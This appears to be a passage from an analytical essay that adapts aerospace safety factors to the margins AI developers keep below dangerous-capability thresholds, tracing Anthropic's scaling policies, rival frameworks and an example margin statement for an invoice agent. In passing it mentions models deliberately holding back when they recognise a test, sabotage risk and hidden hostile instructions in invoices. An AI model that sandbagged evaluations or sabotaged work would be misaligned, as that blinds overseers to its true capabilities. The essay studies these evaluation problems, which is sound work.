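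Suppose a bracket has a limit load of 10 kilonewtons and a strength of 18. Early in the project, the test factor is 1.25, the project factor 1.1 and the model factor 1.2, so the design limit load is 16.5 kilonewtons. With a factor of safety of 1.25, the bracket needs a strength of 20.6, and its margin is −0.13. Tests then show that the model is accurate, and the model factor falls to 1.0. The required strength drops to 17.2 kilonewtons, and the margin of the same bracket rises to +0.05.

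Engineers apply a further factor to launch vehicles to cover failure modes they don't fully understand, interactions between loads, and untested parts of the structure. Agent testers have all of these problems. But ECSS warns that factors of safety do not cover "a lack of engineering effort", so a developer couldn't use a large factor to excuse inadequate testing.

### Larger factors for less testing

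NASA accepts two main ways of testing a structure. For launch vehicles and craft that carry people, engineers normally build a prototype identical to the flight structure and test it to ultimate load. For other spacecraft, they may test the structure that will fly, which NASA calls a protoflight test. They load a metal structure to 1.2 times limit load and then inspect it. To keep the test from damaging the structure, NASA raises the required factor against permanent deformation from 1.0 to 1.25. The protoflight test saves the cost of a second structure, but it doesn't show how the structure would break.

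Engineers who test less generally have to design for more strength. Sandia National Laboratories' *Mechanical Specification* gives the difference for one structure, and NASA does the same for glass.

| Part | Source | Factor with testing | Factor without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | Sandia | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Bonded joints | Sandia | 1.73 | 2.30 |
| Unpressurised glass on robotic craft | NASA | 3.0 | 5.0 |

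In Sandia's figures, leaving out the tests costs about a third more strength for metal and joints alike.

To skip the strength test, a NASA project needs both a larger safety factor and a reason, such as a simple structure with well-known loads or a close resemblance to one that has already passed. A project that can't meet a required factor must write a risk assessment and get a waiver from a designated technical authority. Later missions can't cite the waiver as a precedent.

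A developer can copy an agent exactly, so it can run the equivalent of a prototype test with little extra work. An agent that a customer has connected to tools the developer never saw resembles an untested structure. A larger safety factor would make sense for that agent, but nobody has the record of past failures needed to choose one.

### When the risky error is to underestimate

When testers measure a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon, the main danger is that they will underestimate what the model can do, whereas engineers testing a wing must avoid overestimating the load it can bear. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers failed to bring it out, a failure evaluators call under-elicitation.

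The aircraft formula can be adapted if the model's capability takes the place of the load, and the level of concern takes the place of the strength. As an illustration:

margin = level of concern ÷ (E × G × best measured capability) − 1

The factor E accounts for under-elicitation, and G accounts for improvement before the next test. They serve roughly the same purpose as the European model and project factors.

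Suppose a developer would be concerned about an agent with a time horizon of 40 hours, and the best horizon in its tests is 10 hours. If better prompting might add 30%, and the horizon might double before the next test, the margin is 40 ÷ (1.3 × 2 × 10) − 1 = +0.54. But if the testers have overlooked a set of tools that would triple the horizon, the factor of 1.3 should have been 3, and the margin is 40 ÷ (3 × 2 × 10) − 1 = −0.33.

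Under-elicitation often has ordinary causes. Safety training may make a model refuse a task that it could do, and a model tested halfway through training hasn't yet gone through the later stages that would make it more useful. In its record of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its 2024 evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. A model that recognises a test might also hold back on purpose.

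This changes which version of the model to test. The right version for testing a dangerous capability is the model without its safeguards, even though it is a poor stand-in for the product for most other purposes, because a thief who copied the weights or a user who got past the safeguards would have access to that version.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) built a margin into the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training or delay a release if its safety measures fell behind its models. It designed its tests to give warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a safety buffer of 6× in effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computing that training would have needed without any improvement in methods. Anthropic would test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch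 gains from fine-tuning and tools.

Suppose a model falls just short of triggering the alarm in one test, then triggers it in the next, after its effective compute has grown fourfold. Reaching the dangerous level would still take 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times as much effective compute. This margin equals the aircraft safety factor only by coincidence. It has to cover the time that testing takes and any prompts and tools the testers haven't thought of.

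Anthropic built a safety margin into the pass mark of its tests for whether agents could copy themselves and gather resources. The tests used tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the alarm threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. This measure, called pass@10, overstates a model's reliability, which makes it suitably cautious for testing a dangerous capability. A model with the same chance of success on every try at every task needs only a 6.7% chance to pass half the tasks on average.

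The small number of tasks was a weakness. Anthropic listed five as placeholders, so a model had to pass three to set off the alarm. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try would have failed to do so about 23% of the time.

The safety margin is measured in compute, but a pass mark is a test score. To set the pass mark a factor of six in compute below the dangerous level, testers need to know how quickly scores rise as compute grows. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings. If each doubling adds 10 percentage points to the score, the pass mark should be about 26 points below the dangerous score. If each adds 4 points, it should be about 10 points below. If the ability appears all at once, no pass mark gives any warning.

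Anthropic didn't have this conversion. In October 2024 it acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the 6× buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The second version of its policy, published that month, dropped the 6× figure.

### What replaced the number

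Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), testers had to judge whether a model was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. They had to remove the model's safety training, allow for the resources of a realistic attacker, and informally forecast how much results would improve before the next round of testing. They also had to leave a margin in case someone fine-tuned or stole the model in the following months, although Anthropic called these effects very difficult to estimate. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

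That last rule partly serves as a safety margin, because a lack of knowledge counts against the developer. But the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decided what "sufficiently" meant.

| Version | Required distance from a threshold | When to test or report |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | 6× effective compute | Test every 4× effective compute, and every three months |
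| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to February 2026 | "Sufficiently far" | Test in full after 4× effective compute or six months of other improvements |
| 3.4, from July 2026 | No set distance | Report on risk every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, no longer includes a numerical buffer. Its numbers define the thresholds themselves, not how far below them a model must stay. For example, one way to cross the threshold for automated research is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Another is for AI to contribute to a doubling of the rate of progress.

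Anthropic now recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, instead of using a safety margin expressed as a distance, but it says it can't commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. Its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy still make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, whereas a NASA project manager who wanted a lower safety factor would need someone else's approval. Outside review is required only in some cases, such as when a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information.

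Anthropic had a good reason to drop the buffer, since a number that nobody can measure gives false comfort. But outsiders can no longer see whether the safety margin is shrinking. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to be confident that its models had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, and that this assessment took more subjective judgement than it liked. It responded by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The margin had probably shrunk, but the policy provided no way to measure by how much.

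### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The 2025 frameworks of two other leading developers also had no fixed factor. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and attaches safeguards to each. In the safety report for its o1 model, OpenAI described its test results as a lower bound on capability, because different prompts, more training or longer runs could bring out more.

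A test of a model's dangerous capabilities, like a proof test of a rod's strength, gives only a lower bound. Extra strength makes a rod safer, but a model with more capability than the test showed may be more dangerous, a limitation Anthropic acknowledged in 2023. OpenAI showed similar caution in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent with its High safeguards for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level.

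Google DeepMind came closer to a stated buffer. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 describes an alert threshold, set low enough to warn the company if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Later that year, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but did not reach the dangerous level. This margin is measured in time, so it depends on how well the company can forecast a few months of progress.

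### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns help for people with basic technical training, and the higher one concerns new weapons as destructive as the COVID-19 pandemic or worse. A model crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

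Nobody can say what it would mean for a model to be two thirds of the way to replacing such a specialist, so the judgement has no margin. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company held the same judgement about the previous model, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". The same document mentions a "wider safety margin" for the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, which means that they also block some harmless ones. Testers could put a number on that margin by counting how many requests of each kind a filter blocks.

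Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the biology verdict but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt applies to any margin that relies on extrapolation. In 2024 Anthropic defended its rough predictions by arguing that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. By August 2026 it was less sure, at least about misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its misalignment assessment.

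Engineers also deal with sudden failures. A thin-walled cylinder can buckle well below the load that theory predicts, so engineers multiply the predicted load by a "knockdown factor" based on tests of real cylinders. Even so, NASA cautions that a common value of 0.65 may be unsafe for some composite designs. AI developers have no comparable record of sudden jumps from which to calculate a factor.

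More frequent tests would help somewhat. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that more dangerous models might need a test after every doubling of effective compute. This would shorten the time before anyone noticed a jump in capability, though it wouldn't predict one. Safeguards that don't depend on the test results help more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, the version for general use, is the same underlying model as Mythos with strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If the tests had missed a jump, most users would still face those safeguards.

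### A specimen margin statement

An agent with a narrow job can have a much more definite margin. The statement below illustrates this with invented figures for an agent that enters suppliers' invoices into a company's accounts and has no permission to make payments.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Specimen | The model, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards in use on 1 December |
| Load | Number of invoices in a batch |
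| Failure criterion | At least one wrong amount or supplier in the finished batch |
| Test | 200 batches at each of six sizes, from 20 to 200 invoices |
| Failure threshold | 120 invoices, the size at which 5% of batches fail (95% interval: 90 to 160) |
| Expected service load | 40 invoices, the largest batch likely in a year, based on two years of records |
| Factor | 1.5 for unexpectedly large batches × 1.2 for prediction error = 1.8 |
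| Margin | 90 ÷ (1.8 × 40) − 1 = +0.25 |
| Rule-breaking | None seen in 1,200 batches (95% upper limit: 1 in 400) |
| Untested conditions | Foreign currencies, outages of the accounting system, hostile instructions hidden in invoices |
| Valid until | Any change to the specimen |

The margin uses the lower end of the interval because the best estimate, 120 invoices, would give a margin of +0.67 and hide how uncertain the threshold is. Rule-breaking has its own line because a 5% failure rate may be tolerable for typing errors, which a bookkeeper can correct, but not for misconduct.

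The factor of 1.2 reflects the error in a prediction that the developer wrote down before the test. The developer expected a threshold of 140 invoices, which was 17% too high, so its predictions for mixtures of invoices that it didn't test could be wrong by a similar amount. If later predictions are accurate, the developer can lower this factor to 1.0, as satellite engineers do, which raises the margin to +0.5.

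The owner can also derive a limit from the statement. Since 90 ÷ 1.8 = 50, a separate program could split any batch of more than 50 invoices before the agent receives it. It could also send foreign-currency invoices to a person until someone has tested the agent on them.
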